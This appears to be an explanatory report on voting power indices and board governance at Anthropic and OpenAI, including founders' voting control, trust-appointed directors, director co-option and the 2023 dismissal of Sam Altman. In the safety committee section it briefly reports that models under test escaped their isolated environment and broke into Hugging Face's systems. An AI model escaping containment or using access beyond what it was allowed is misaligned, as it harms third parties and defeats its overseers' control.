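*φ*ᵢ = the sum of (*s* − 1)! × (*n* − *s*)! ÷ *n*!

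The sum covers every coalition in which voter *i* is a swing, and *s* is the number of members in that coalition. The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! counts as 1. The formula counts the orders in which the other *s* − 1 members arrive before voter *i* and everyone else arrives after.

### Three voters by hand

Let A have 50 votes, B have 49 and C have 1, with a quota of 51. No voter can win alone, which leaves four coalitions to check.

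| Coalition | Votes | Result | Swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100 | Wins | A |
| A and B | 99 | Wins | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | Wins | A, C |
| B and C | 50 | Loses | None |

A has three swings, B has one and C has one. The Banzhaf indices are therefore 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. A's swing probability is 3 ÷ 2² = 3/4.

In the Shapley–Shubik index, each swing in a coalition of two counts for 1! × 1! ÷ 3! = 1/6, and each swing in the coalition of three counts for 2! × 0! ÷ 3! = 1/3. A gets 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each.

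The indices give different values for A's lead because Banzhaf treats all coalitions as equally likely, while Shapley and Shubik treat all orders as equally likely. Both indices give B and C exactly the same power, even though B has 49 times as many votes.

### Anthropic's founders

On general shareholder matters, Founder LLC's single share carries 50.1% of Anthropic's votes. The Class A shareholders hold the other 49.9%, as Financial Express notes. If a decision needs a simple majority, a coalition wins if and only if it includes Founder LLC. Founder LLC is therefore the only swing voter, so by either formula its index is 1 and everyone else's is 0. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), investors in the November 2026 offering paid $81.3 billion for about 980 million shares. On these matters, those shares have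 a combined index of 0.

Voting inside Founder LLC is a second game, with seven founders, one vote each and a quota of four. A founder is a swing only in a coalition of exactly four. There are 20 ways to choose three partners from the other six, so each founder has 20 of the 140 total swings, or 1/7. Each founder's swing probability is 20 ÷ 2⁶, or about 31%. The Shapley–Shubik index is also 1/7, because the fourth founder to join is always pivotal and each founder is equally likely to be fourth.

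Each founder's own Class A shares carry about 1.6% of the company's votes. They make no difference as long as Founder LLC casts its vote, but they could matter if the founders cannot agree on how it should vote. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's commentary on the drafts of the prospectus, explains that the LLC's share is then voted in proportion to everyone else's votes.

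Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three against three. Their personal holdings are nearly equal and cancel out, so the remaining Class A shareholders decide. A proposal can pass with four founders, or with three founders and most of the other shareholders. If those shareholders all voted the same way, they would in effect take the missing founder's place, with an index of 1/7. While the founders' share exists, public investors have power over general matters only when the founders are split like this.

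The quota matters as much as the weights. If a decision needed two-thirds of the votes, Founder LLC could block it but not pass it. Even if all seven founders added their own shares to Founder LLC's, their votes would total about 61%.

A voting power index also applies to only one kind of decision. For example, Founder LLC has an index of 1 in electing three of Anthropic's seven directors and 0 in electing the four that the trust chooses.

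### The board with an empty seat

A board of seven directors with one vote each and a quota of four is the same game as Founder LLC, and each director's index is 1/7. Anthropic had such a board for about five weeks. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the trust, dates the seventh director's appointment to 14 April 2026 and Jay Kreps's resignation to 22 May.

His departure left six directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had an extra vote to break ties. The simplest way to model this is to give him two votes and everyone else one, and to require four of the seven votes to pass a proposal. In a three-three split, his side then has four votes and wins. Without his support, a proposal needs four of the other five directors, as it would under ordinary majority voting among six directors.

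For the Shapley–Shubik index, imagine the six directors joining one at a time.

1. If the chief executive joins first or second, at most one vote is there before him, and his two bring the total to no more than three. He is not pivotal.
2. If he joins third or fourth, two or three votes are there already, and his two carry the total to four or five. He is pivotal.
3. If he joins fifth or sixth, the proposal has already passed.

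He is pivotal in two positions out of six, which gives him an index of 1/3. The other five directors share the remaining 2/3 equally, so each has 2/15.

Banzhaf's count gives the same answer. The chief executive is a swing when he has two or three partners among the other five directors. There are 10 ways to choose two and 10 ways to choose three, so he has 20 swings. Any other director is a swing when the rest of the coalition has exactly three votes, either from the chief executive and one of the other four (4 ways) or from three of the other four (4 ways). Each of the five therefore has 8 swings. The total is 20 + 40 = 60, so the chief executive's index is 20/60 = 1/3 and each other director's is 8/60 = 2/15.

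The resignation raised the chief executive's index from 14% to 33% and lowered every other remaining director's from 14% to 13%. The trust lost more, because its directors would have beaten the other three 4 to 3 on a full board and would now lose to them by one vote.

| Board | Chief executive | Each other director | Trust's directors against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven directors | 1/7 | 1/7 | Win, 4 to 3 |
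| Six directors, chief executive breaks ties | 1/3 | 2/15 | Lose, 4 to 3 |
| Six directors, nobody breaks ties | 1/6 | 1/6 | Deadlock, 3 to 3 |

The last row applies when the chief executive has a conflict of interest and so loses the extra vote. A tied proposal then fails. The trust's three directors therefore could not have dismissed him over the objections of the other three unless he did not vote at all, which would have made the vote three to two. The trustees could have regained their majority at any time by filling the vacant seat.

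The same approach works for approval rights, such as the 2025 rule that certain decisions needed either the investors' director or 61% of a five-member board. Three directors could pass such a decision if they included the investors' director, and otherwise it took four. This is a game with a quota of four in which the investors' director has two votes and the others have one each. The investors' director is pivotal when joining third or fourth out of five, which gives a Shapley–Shubik index of 2/5, compared with 3/20 for each of the others. The rule therefore made the investors' director more than twice as powerful as any other director on those decisions, without formally granting extra votes.

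### Whether the listing changed the board

The vacant board seat probably remained empty after the listing. The Tech Portal reported on 19 November that the trust's share elects four of the seven directors, but that figure counts the seats the trust may fill, whether or not they are occupied. NDTV Profit more carefully describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorised seats". Financial Express's account of shareholdings in the prospectus includes only the six directors who served before the listing. A seventh director would normally appear in such a list even without owning shares, as the investors' director, Yasmin Razavi, does.

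It is less clear whether the chief executive still breaks ties. The charter that loops examined in early October included that rule, but loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the listing. The amendment had to at least create the founders' share. The charter that took effect at the listing would settle the question. The middle row of the table describes the board if the tie rule survived and the seat is still empty, and the last row describes it if the rule is gone.

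### Votes and money

Founders of technology companies often keep a majority of the votes while owning a small part of the business. According to Legal 500, the first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus had no such arrangement, but a later draft added one, called the founders' share. Each founder holds about 3.2% of the Class A shares after the offering, so at one vote a share the seven founders would have had about 22% of the votes. With the founders' share, they have about 61% when they all agree.

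The founders' economic stake is much smaller than their voting power. The Tech Portal valued Anthropic's outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion at the offering price of $83, which implies roughly 13 billion shares. The founders kept about 1.7 billion, including some options, or around 13% of the company. Any four of them together own about 7% and can decide every general shareholder vote.

Mark Zuckerberg's voting power at Meta comes from shares that carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. If a fraction *f* of a company's shares have ten votes and the rest have one, the ten-vote shares carry 10*f* ÷ (1 + 9*f*) of all votes. They carry half the votes when *f* is 1/11, or about 9% of the stock. Benzinga reported in August 2026 that Zuckerberg held about 60% of Meta's votes. He owns nearly all of the ten-vote shares, so the formula implies an economic stake of about 13%.

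Under a majority rule, 60% of the votes gives no more power than 50.1%, but it leaves a margin if the holder's share drops. Zuckerberg's percentage falls if he sells ten-vote shares or Meta issues many new ones, whereas the Anthropic founders' 50.1% is fixed. Founders whose margin shrinks may try to change the rules. Legal 500 reports that a lawsuit in Delaware in autumn 2026 challenged a reorganisation of Meta's shares meant to preserve Zuckerberg's control. It also reports that the founders of the internet company Cloudflare were in the same court after trying to add such control seven years after the company listed.

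Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, has three classes of stock, with ten votes, one vote and no votes per share. According to its 2025 proxy statement, the document that companies send shareholders before an annual meeting, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half the votes, roughly a quarter each. They can sell their non-voting shares without giving up any votes.

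Elon Musk also has protection similar to that of ten-vote shares at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Benzinga describes his voting power there as significant but gives no percentage. Older regulatory filings reported that he held about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes, but they predate the merger with xAI and the listing in June 2026. Readers can look for his current share in the prospectus and later filings.

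In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Anthropic with Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies and notes that only one of Anthropic's five share classes was for sale. The comparison holds for shareholder votes but not for the board, because neither Zuckerberg nor Musk has to share the choice of directors with an independent trust.

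### Control through a chain of companies

When one company owns shares in another, which owns shares in a third, money and control pass down the chain differently. Suppose someone owns 51% of one company, which owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third. Their economic stake in the third is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13%. But they decide how the first company votes, and therefore how the second votes, so their voting power index in the third company is 1.

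Berle and Means described how the Van Sweringen brothers used a stack of holding companies to control railroads with more than $2 billion in assets by investing less than $20 million.

A researcher can trace control by finding who can pass a decision at the company, then who can decide how that holder votes. At Anthropic, this leads to Founder LLC and then to any four founders, or to the trustees for the board seats that the trust fills. Kingston counted three trustees in 2026. If they act by simple majority, any two can choose most of the board. With five trustees, the number Anthropic intends, it would take three.

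A chain of control can pass through a minority shareholder. The OpenAI Foundation holds about a quarter of the shares in OpenAI's commercial company but has a voting power index of 1 in choosing the company's directors, meaning it can decide the outcome alone.

When a link gives less than full control, the swing probabilities multiply, provided the group at each lower level is as likely to vote yes as no. Suppose a seven-member group like Founder LLC held A's 50 votes in the three-voter example. A member would swing the group's decision with probability 20/64, and the group would swing the final result with probability 3/4, so each member would decide the final result with probability 20/64 × 3/4 = 15/64, or about 23%.

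### What the indices assume

Neither index uses information about what voters want. This makes them useful for comparing voting rules before anyone has voted, but they can be very inaccurate as predictions.

The 1929 proxy fight at Standard Oil of Indiana shows how much the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf measures can differ. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5% of the company and the rest was widely spread. For the Shapley–Shubik index, shareholders are assumed to join a coalition one by one in random order. Rockefeller is pivotal if the small holders who join before him bring between 35.5% and 50% of all the votes. That range covers 14.5 of the 85.5 percentage points they hold, so his index is 14.5 ÷ 85.5, or 17%. Under Banzhaf's approach, his swing probability would be practically 100%, because 1,000 equal small holders who each tossed a coin would almost always split evenly enough for him to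 decide the result.

Neither number describes what happened. Rockefeller won, but only after a hard campaign among shareholders who were not tossing coins.

The disagreement matters less on a small board with equal votes, where the indices are often identical. The method's safest conclusions need no assumption about probability. For example, four directors voting together outvote three, and a holder of 50.1% of the votes wins every majority vote.

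Alliances can change how much voting power founders have. Two of Anthropic's seven founders who always voted together would have a combined index of 1/3, more than the 2/7 they would have separately. Three who always voted together would have 3/5, leaving each of the other founders with 1/10, and four would have 1. The calculation doesn't distinguish a lasting friendship from a passing coincidence of views, and it cannot show which alliances exist.

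The indices also don't account for who decides what comes to a vote. A chief executive can prevent a decision without using any votes by never presenting the proposal to the board. Bachrach and Baratz thought Dahl had missed this kind of power. The votes of uninformed directors still count as swings, even if, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, the executives have in practice made the decision. A high index means that a voter could change many outcomes, which is closer to formal authority than to actual control.

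### When a group counts as one voter

Because blocs have such large effects, the main judgment is whom to group together. The clearest case is a rule that binds everyone in a group to the same vote, which is why Founder LLC is one voter in Anthropic's shareholder elections. Votes held by proxy should also count as the proxy holder's. Dario Amodei's total should therefore include about 4.6 million shares belonging to charitable funds, which Financial Express reports he has irrevocable authority to vote.

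When no binding rule makes a group vote together, the useful evidence is what its members do when they disagree. Page and Brin's voting power, for example, depends heavily on whether they act as a bloc. If they vote separately and all other shareholders act as one bloc, any two of the three can win, so each has an index of 1/3. If the two founders always vote together, they have a combined index of 1 and the other shareholders have 0. Decades of agreement may show that they are a bloc, or only that they have never wanted different things. A sensible analyst calculates the index both ways and looks for a past dispute that would support one of the two assumptions.

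The directors elected by Anthropic's trust are a harder case. The trustees can remove them, which gives the directors a reason to vote together, but each has a legal duty to use their own judgment. The group's membership is also uncertain. By process of elimination, loops concluded that Liddell was the trust's third director, alongside Hastings and Narasimhan. Kingston, writing earlier, thought Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei as a trust appointee. If Kingston was right, a calculation that sets the trust's directors against the chief executive would have counted Daniela Amodei, his sister, as voting against him.

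## Who sits on the board and whom they depend on

Counting votes shows which directors could outvote a chief executive. Whether they would do so depends on who put them on the board, what they stand to lose and how much they know. A researcher can examine a board seat by seat by asking five questions about each director:

1. Who chose the director, and whose consent did the choice need?
2. Did the director join before or after the current chief executive took office?
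3. What else links the director to executives or investors, such as a job, a contract, an investment or a family tie?
4. How much time can the director give, and does the director know enough to question the experts?
5. Who can remove the director or decline to renew the term?

Most of the information about directors and their dependencies is in a listed company's prospectus and proxy statements. At a private company, the directors' own businesses are often a better source. For example, two bankers joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026, and OpenAI's website profiles both of their companies as customers.

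The question about consent matters at Anthropic, where the trust's directors are supposed to hold four of the seven seats. According to an Associated Press report on the listing documents, carried by Boston 25 News in November 2026, the trust elects only three of them by itself. It nominates the fourth, but appointing or removing that director requires the agreement of the board's nominating committee, which, according to the report, the founders were expected to control. The founders also dominate the vote for the other three seats. On this account, the trust can fill three seats without the founders' agreement, one short of a majority.

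Directors can also depend on executives for future jobs. Fidji Simo, then head of the delivery company Instacart, joined OpenAI's board in March 2024, NTD reported. In 2025 she took a senior executive job at OpenAI, reporting to its chief executive, Sam Altman. That doesn't mean she went easy on him as a director, but any director who might want a job from the chief executive has a reason to stay on good terms with him, and a list of past employers won't reveal that reason.

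Directors surveyed by the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership organization, have typically reported spending about 250 hours a year on each board, or roughly five hours a week. Directors who also run large companies may struggle to give more than that. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this makes it more likely that executives decide in practice.

### Independence on paper

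Stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. On the New York Stock Exchange, a director counts as independent only if the board itself determines that the director has no "material relationship" with the company. Some ties automatically rule out independence, including working for the company in the past three years, receiving more than $120,000 from it in a year apart from directors' fees, and working for a business whose trade with it exceeds $1 million a year or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater. Nasdaq has a similar rule, with a trade limit of $200,000 or 5% of the revenue of whichever business receives the money.

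These limits allow large payments when a director runs a large company. Robin Vince, one of the two bankers on OpenAI's boards, is chief executive of BNY, which had revenue of about $18.6 billion in 2024. If OpenAI were listed in New York, BNY could pay it about $370 million a year without automatically disqualifying him. The actual payments are not public and may be far smaller.

The automatic tests also leave out most friendships. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), the finance scholars Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim looked for social ties between directors and chief executives at Fortune 100 companies, such as a shared university, home region or military background. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were when social ties also counted. Boards that passed both tests paid chief executives less, and their decisions to replace a chief executive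 depended more on the company's results. The study doesn't prove that social ties caused these differences, because weak chief executives may end up with both stricter boards and lower pay.

### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen proposed a simpler test in *Co-opted Boards* (2014). They call a director co-opted if the director joined after the current chief executive took office:

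co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

One measure of a board's dependence on the chief executive is the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. The reasoning is that chief executives usually influence the choice of new directors, who may feel loyal to them in return. Directors who joined earlier have no such reason for loyalty. The measure requires only a list of directors and the dates when they and the chief executive started, so an outsider can calculate it for almost any company.

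Coles, Daniel and Naveen studied large and medium-sized American listed companies, mostly from the S&P 1500 index, between 1996 and 2010. On average, a little under half the directors were co-opted, meaning they had joined the board after the chief executive took office. Where the proportion was higher, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after poor performance. Their pay was also higher, without a matching increase in how closely it was tied to performance, and their companies invested more. The proportion of directors who were both independent and already on the board when the chief executive took office predicted oversight better than the proportion who were independent.

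One objection is that good chief executives tend to stay longer, and co-option rises automatically the longer they stay. A board may then be heavily co-opted and reluctant to dismiss its chief executive because the chief executive is doing well. Coles, Daniel and Naveen adjusted for length of service. They also studied companies that had to add independent directors under exchange rules adopted after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, because those appointments had a cause outside the company. This makes the finding more credible, though directors were not assigned to companies at random.

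The measure also counts every director appointed after the chief executive took office as the chief executive's choice, but an investor may have forced the appointment. Longer-serving directors can be loyal to the chief executive too, because they may have made the hire and would have to admit a mistake to reverse it.

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, argues that chief executives tell a board less if they expect it to use the information against them. Shareholders might therefore get better advice, and sometimes better results, from less strict directors. This is a reason to have some co-opted directors, but it is less reassuring when the board's main job is to stop something dangerous.

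### OpenAI's directors, seat by seat

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for OpenAI Group, the company the Foundation controls. Nearly the same people sit on both, as news reports often say and OpenAI's own publications confirm. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors, seven of whom also served on the company's board. In July, the Foundation announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince were joining both boards. In September, it added Paul Christiano to its own board, with only an observer's seat at the company.

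That makes 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, gives the same count. OpenAI has not announced anyone who sits only on the company's board, so all nine of the company's voting directors appear to be Foundation directors too.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, listed commercial ties for six of the ten directors serving just before Christiano joined.

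| Director | Joined | Boards | Commercial ties listed by the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Both | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Bret Taylor, chair | 2023 | Both | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman, chief executive | 2015, returned 2024 | Both | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | 2024 | Both | None |
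| Nicole Seligman | 2024 | Both | None |
| Paul Nakasone | 2024 | Both | None |
| Zico Kolter | 2024 | Foundation only | None |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | 2025 | Both | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data centre fund |
| David Vélez | 2026 | Both | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | 2026 | Both | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Paul Christiano | 2026 | Foundation only | Joined after the campaign made its list |

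All six directors with listed ties, including Altman, sit on the company's nine-member board. The other three have no listed ties. OpenAI promised California that most of the company's directors would be independent, which means at least five. It meets that promise only if at least two of the five directors with ties, not counting Altman, qualify as independent. Under the agreement, the company's board decides who qualifies.

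How serious a tie is depends on how much the director would lose if the relationship ended. A large bank that buys AI tools can switch supplier, so Vince probably doesn't need Altman's goodwill. Sierra sells products built on OpenAI's models and might suffer more from losing good terms. But a tie does not determine a director's vote. D'Angelo was running Quora when he helped dismiss Altman in 2023, and he is the only member of that board still serving, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

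Kolter, a professor of machine learning, and Christiano, who from 2017 to 2021 led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions, know the most about AI safety. Neither has a vote on the company's board. Christiano also works for the part of the US government that tests advanced AI models, where he will take no part in model evaluations or in any work that concerns OpenAI.

### Calculating co-option at OpenAI and Anthropic

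Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, and D'Angelo is the only current outside director who joined the board before then. Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since its founding in 2021. The calculation below counts both chief executives as board members but not as co-opted directors. It assumes Anthropic's vacant seat has not been filled.

| Board | Appointed after the chief executive took office | Co-option |
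|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 9 of 11 | 82% |
| Anthropic | 4 of 6 | 67% |

All three figures are well above the average in the study by Coles, Daniel and Naveen. OpenAI's figures depend partly on when Altman's term is taken to begin. If it began with his return in November 2023, and Taylor counts as arriving with him, co-option falls to 67% at the company and 73% at the Foundation.

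Anthropic's figure is harder to interpret because Amodei has been chief executive from the start, so every later director counts as co-opted, however the company chose them. These four are the investors' director and the three whom the trust apparently elected. The only director besides Amodei who does not count as co-opted is his sister Daniela, so the measure classes her as less beholden to him than the other four.

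At a founder-led company, it makes more sense to ask which directors needed the chief executive's or founders' agreement to join. Those four directors at Anthropic did not formally need it, but a researcher would still want to know who suggested each of them.

It is harder to tell whom the board depends on at OpenAI. Altman sits on the Foundation's board, which chooses its own members. He formally has one of its 11 votes, but the record doesn't show how often the others would appoint somebody he opposed.

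### The terms OpenAI agreed with two states

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, incorporated in Delaware and based in California. In 2024 it proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's oversight. The attorneys general of both states supervise charities on the public's behalf, so they could object. OpenAI dropped that plan in 2025 and proposed a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would still control. In October 2025 the attorneys general agreed not to oppose it, in return for commitments from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

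The most important commitment in the agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of share called Class N. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give those shares up. It must also approve any change to the company's mission, any sale of the company and most new shares that carry a vote for directors.

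The word "sole" applies to appointing directors but not to removing them. The agreement also exempts some issues of Class B shares from the rule on new shares that can vote for directors, which would be unnecessary if Class B shares had no such vote. Other shareholders may therefore have some part in removing directors, even though they can't choose replacements. Both details are worth checking against the company's charter.

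When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On everything else they balance several interests, as directors of any public benefit corporation do. Which rule applies depends on what counts as "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained this.

Both states also wanted some Foundation directors to stay off the company's board. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation had to have at least two such directors within a year, including the chair of the safety committee. Christiano's appointment met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

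California's version called for "at least one current" Foundation director, besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone, which suggested that someone would leave the company's board. Christiano was new, so nobody left. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment satisfied the agreement. But if "current" meant a director already serving in October 2025, OpenAI did not do quite what it had promised. Moving an existing director would have reduced the number of people who sit on both boards from nine to eight.

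Other terms rely heavily on the people they are meant to restrain. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it. The attorneys general get advance notice of major changes, and California's must receive 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to a reduction in its appointment rights. This notice gives an attorney general time to go to court but no power to veto the change.

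### The safety committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety across OpenAI. It can demand safeguards or halt a model's release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own release standards. The California agreement also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions. OpenAI has not published that contract.

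Kolter chairs the committee. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he must receive the information its directors regularly get and anything else they receive about safety. He has this access without sharing the directors' duties to shareholders. But his information depends on what executives tell the board.

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more data before its final review. His testimony is the best public evidence that the Foundation uses its authority. Kolter added that nobody had pushed back, so the delays don't show what would happen if executives strongly disagreed.

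The committee may also lack the time and staff to find problems itself. Its members are part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March and still had no chief executive. It is entitled to staff and resources from the company free of charge, and if the two disagree about what it reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee is short of help, the Foundation has apparently not made full use of that right.

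The same concern arose in the summer of 2026, when models OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There had been warning signs since May. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

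Most of the committee's members may also sit on OpenAI's board. When OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024, it named Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. If all four remain, Christiano's arrival makes five, three of whom are company directors. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He urged people to judge the companies by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

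### One group of people on two boards

OpenAI says the boards overlap so that mission and commercial success advance together, and "to avoid fragmented governance". Parent companies routinely put their own people on the boards of businesses they control, because directors who attend both sets of meetings learn about problems sooner. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the overlap makes the Foundation more likely to be informed. A separate Foundation board might have the right to intervene but learn too late that it should.

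Critics reply that the directors are overseeing themselves. If the company's board makes a poor decision, the Foundation's board is supposed to correct it or replace the directors responsible. But nine of the Foundation board's 11 members would have taken part in that decision. Assuming the Foundation decides by simple majority, the other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need votes from four of those nine to act.

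Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony provides some evidence of intervention. The earlier lack of evidence might also be because the company avoided decisions it expected the nonprofit to block. But the known interventions came through a committee whose chair is not on the company's board, so they are little evidence of whether the nine directors who sit on both boards would overrule themselves.

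The overlap probably does the least harm on safety, where directors must put the mission first on either board. It matters more when the Foundation and the company's other shareholders are dividing money. Not For Private Gain gives the example of OpenAI's proposal that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. OpenAI did not say whether it would issue new shares, which would dilute every owner, or take them from existing holders such as the Foundation. If the Foundation alone gave up shares, other investors would lose nothing. Directors with duties to both sides would have to approve such a deal, and it is not publicly known whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

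Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that the Foundation's directors may also do too much, harming both investors and their own mission. The directors answer to no shareholders, and nobody can design a bonus that rewards them for benefiting humanity. Fried and Reiter regard Altman's 2023 dismissal as an example. Most critics instead expect such directors to do too little, because the company needs money from investors and the cooperation of its founders and staff. The present board looks less likely to repeat the dismissal, since most of its members joined after Altman's return and several run businesses that benefit from OpenAI's success. This may make the board steadier, but it also makes it less likely to confront him.

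### What a stock market listing might change

OpenAI confidentially submitted draft listing documents to the US securities regulator in June 2026. According to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*, the company said it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company. Its finance chief told employees in August that OpenAI would be public in 2027 or sooner.

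The clearest change so far is in the board's membership. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments of Vélez and Vince to a possible listing in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Vince will chair the audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to recruit people with financial experience. But both men joined the Foundation's board too, so preparations for the listing also changed who oversees the company on the public's behalf.

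The Foundation's formal rights had not changed by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain reported no amendments to the company's charter since the restructuring. The campaign asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N shares and the safety committee's contract would survive a stock exchange listing. Exchange rules would probably not protect the board's independence, because they exempt a company from needing an independent majority if one holder has more than half the votes for directors, as the Foundation appears to. OpenAI's promise to California would still require an independent majority.

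## Reconstructing contested decisions

Directors' business ties and appointment dates suggest how they might act in a dispute, but past disputes are better evidence. Dahl based his study of New Haven on such disputes. A researcher can study a company the same way, by finding decisions that powerful people disagreed on and working out who got their way.

The researcher should choose decisions for their importance, before looking at who won. Dismissing a chief executive, selling the company or changing its legal form would all qualify if at least two people or groups with some power wanted different things. The model delays that Kolter testified about don't qualify, because nobody resisted them.

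For each decision, the researcher records what each side wanted before anyone knew the outcome. Messages and memos from the time are the best source, because people tend to revise their accounts of what they wanted afterwards. The governing documents in force on that date show who had the right to decide. The researcher then compares the result, including any partial concessions, with what each side wanted, and establishes how the winning side got its way. A chief executive who overcomes the directors' continued opposition by threatening to leave and take the staff along shows much stronger evidence of control than one who persuades the directors to change their minds.

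People can also get what they want by luck. If a board would have made the same decision without a particular director, the outcome is no evidence of that director's power.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On the morning of 17 November 2023, the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had six directors. Three worked there: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

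The directors had a strong legal position. They chose their own successors and fully controlled the for-profit company that employed OpenAI's staff. Microsoft owned 49% of that company and had committed up to $13 billion, but it had no seat on the board. As far as Fried and Reiter could tell, the directors' only obligation was to pursue the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI had told investors in writing that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

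If a dismissal needed a simple majority, it took four of the six votes, so the three outside directors needed one of the executives to join them, and Sutskever did. Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath in October 2025, and excerpts are online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He agreed that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was not "obviously friendly" with Altman. He had considered proposing the removal for at least a year, but it did not seem feasible until several directors left in quick succession. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd all left in 2023.

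### What the directors said they were not told

Most of the first-hand evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the rival xAI, accused them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich insiders. Witnesses at the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026 described the dismissal in detail.

The directors' main complaint was that they could not rely on what Altman told them. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure needed its leaders to keep the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts" about trusting Altman (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She described lies, resistance to oversight and "repeated crisis events", and said senior managers had also raised concerns. Toner also said that a pattern of behavior, not any single act, led to the dismissal (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, live trial coverage).

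Toner learned about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Zilis, then a director, recalled "extreme concern" on the board about the release. But Altman kept his job for another year. The directors had apparently accepted being poorly informed, which in Aghion and Tirole's model means leaving most decisions to the executives.

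A second complaint concerned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI has said his ownership was temporary and that he did not profit from it, and it transferred control of the fund in 2024. Even if he made no money, the directors needed to know he owned the fund to judge how independent he was.

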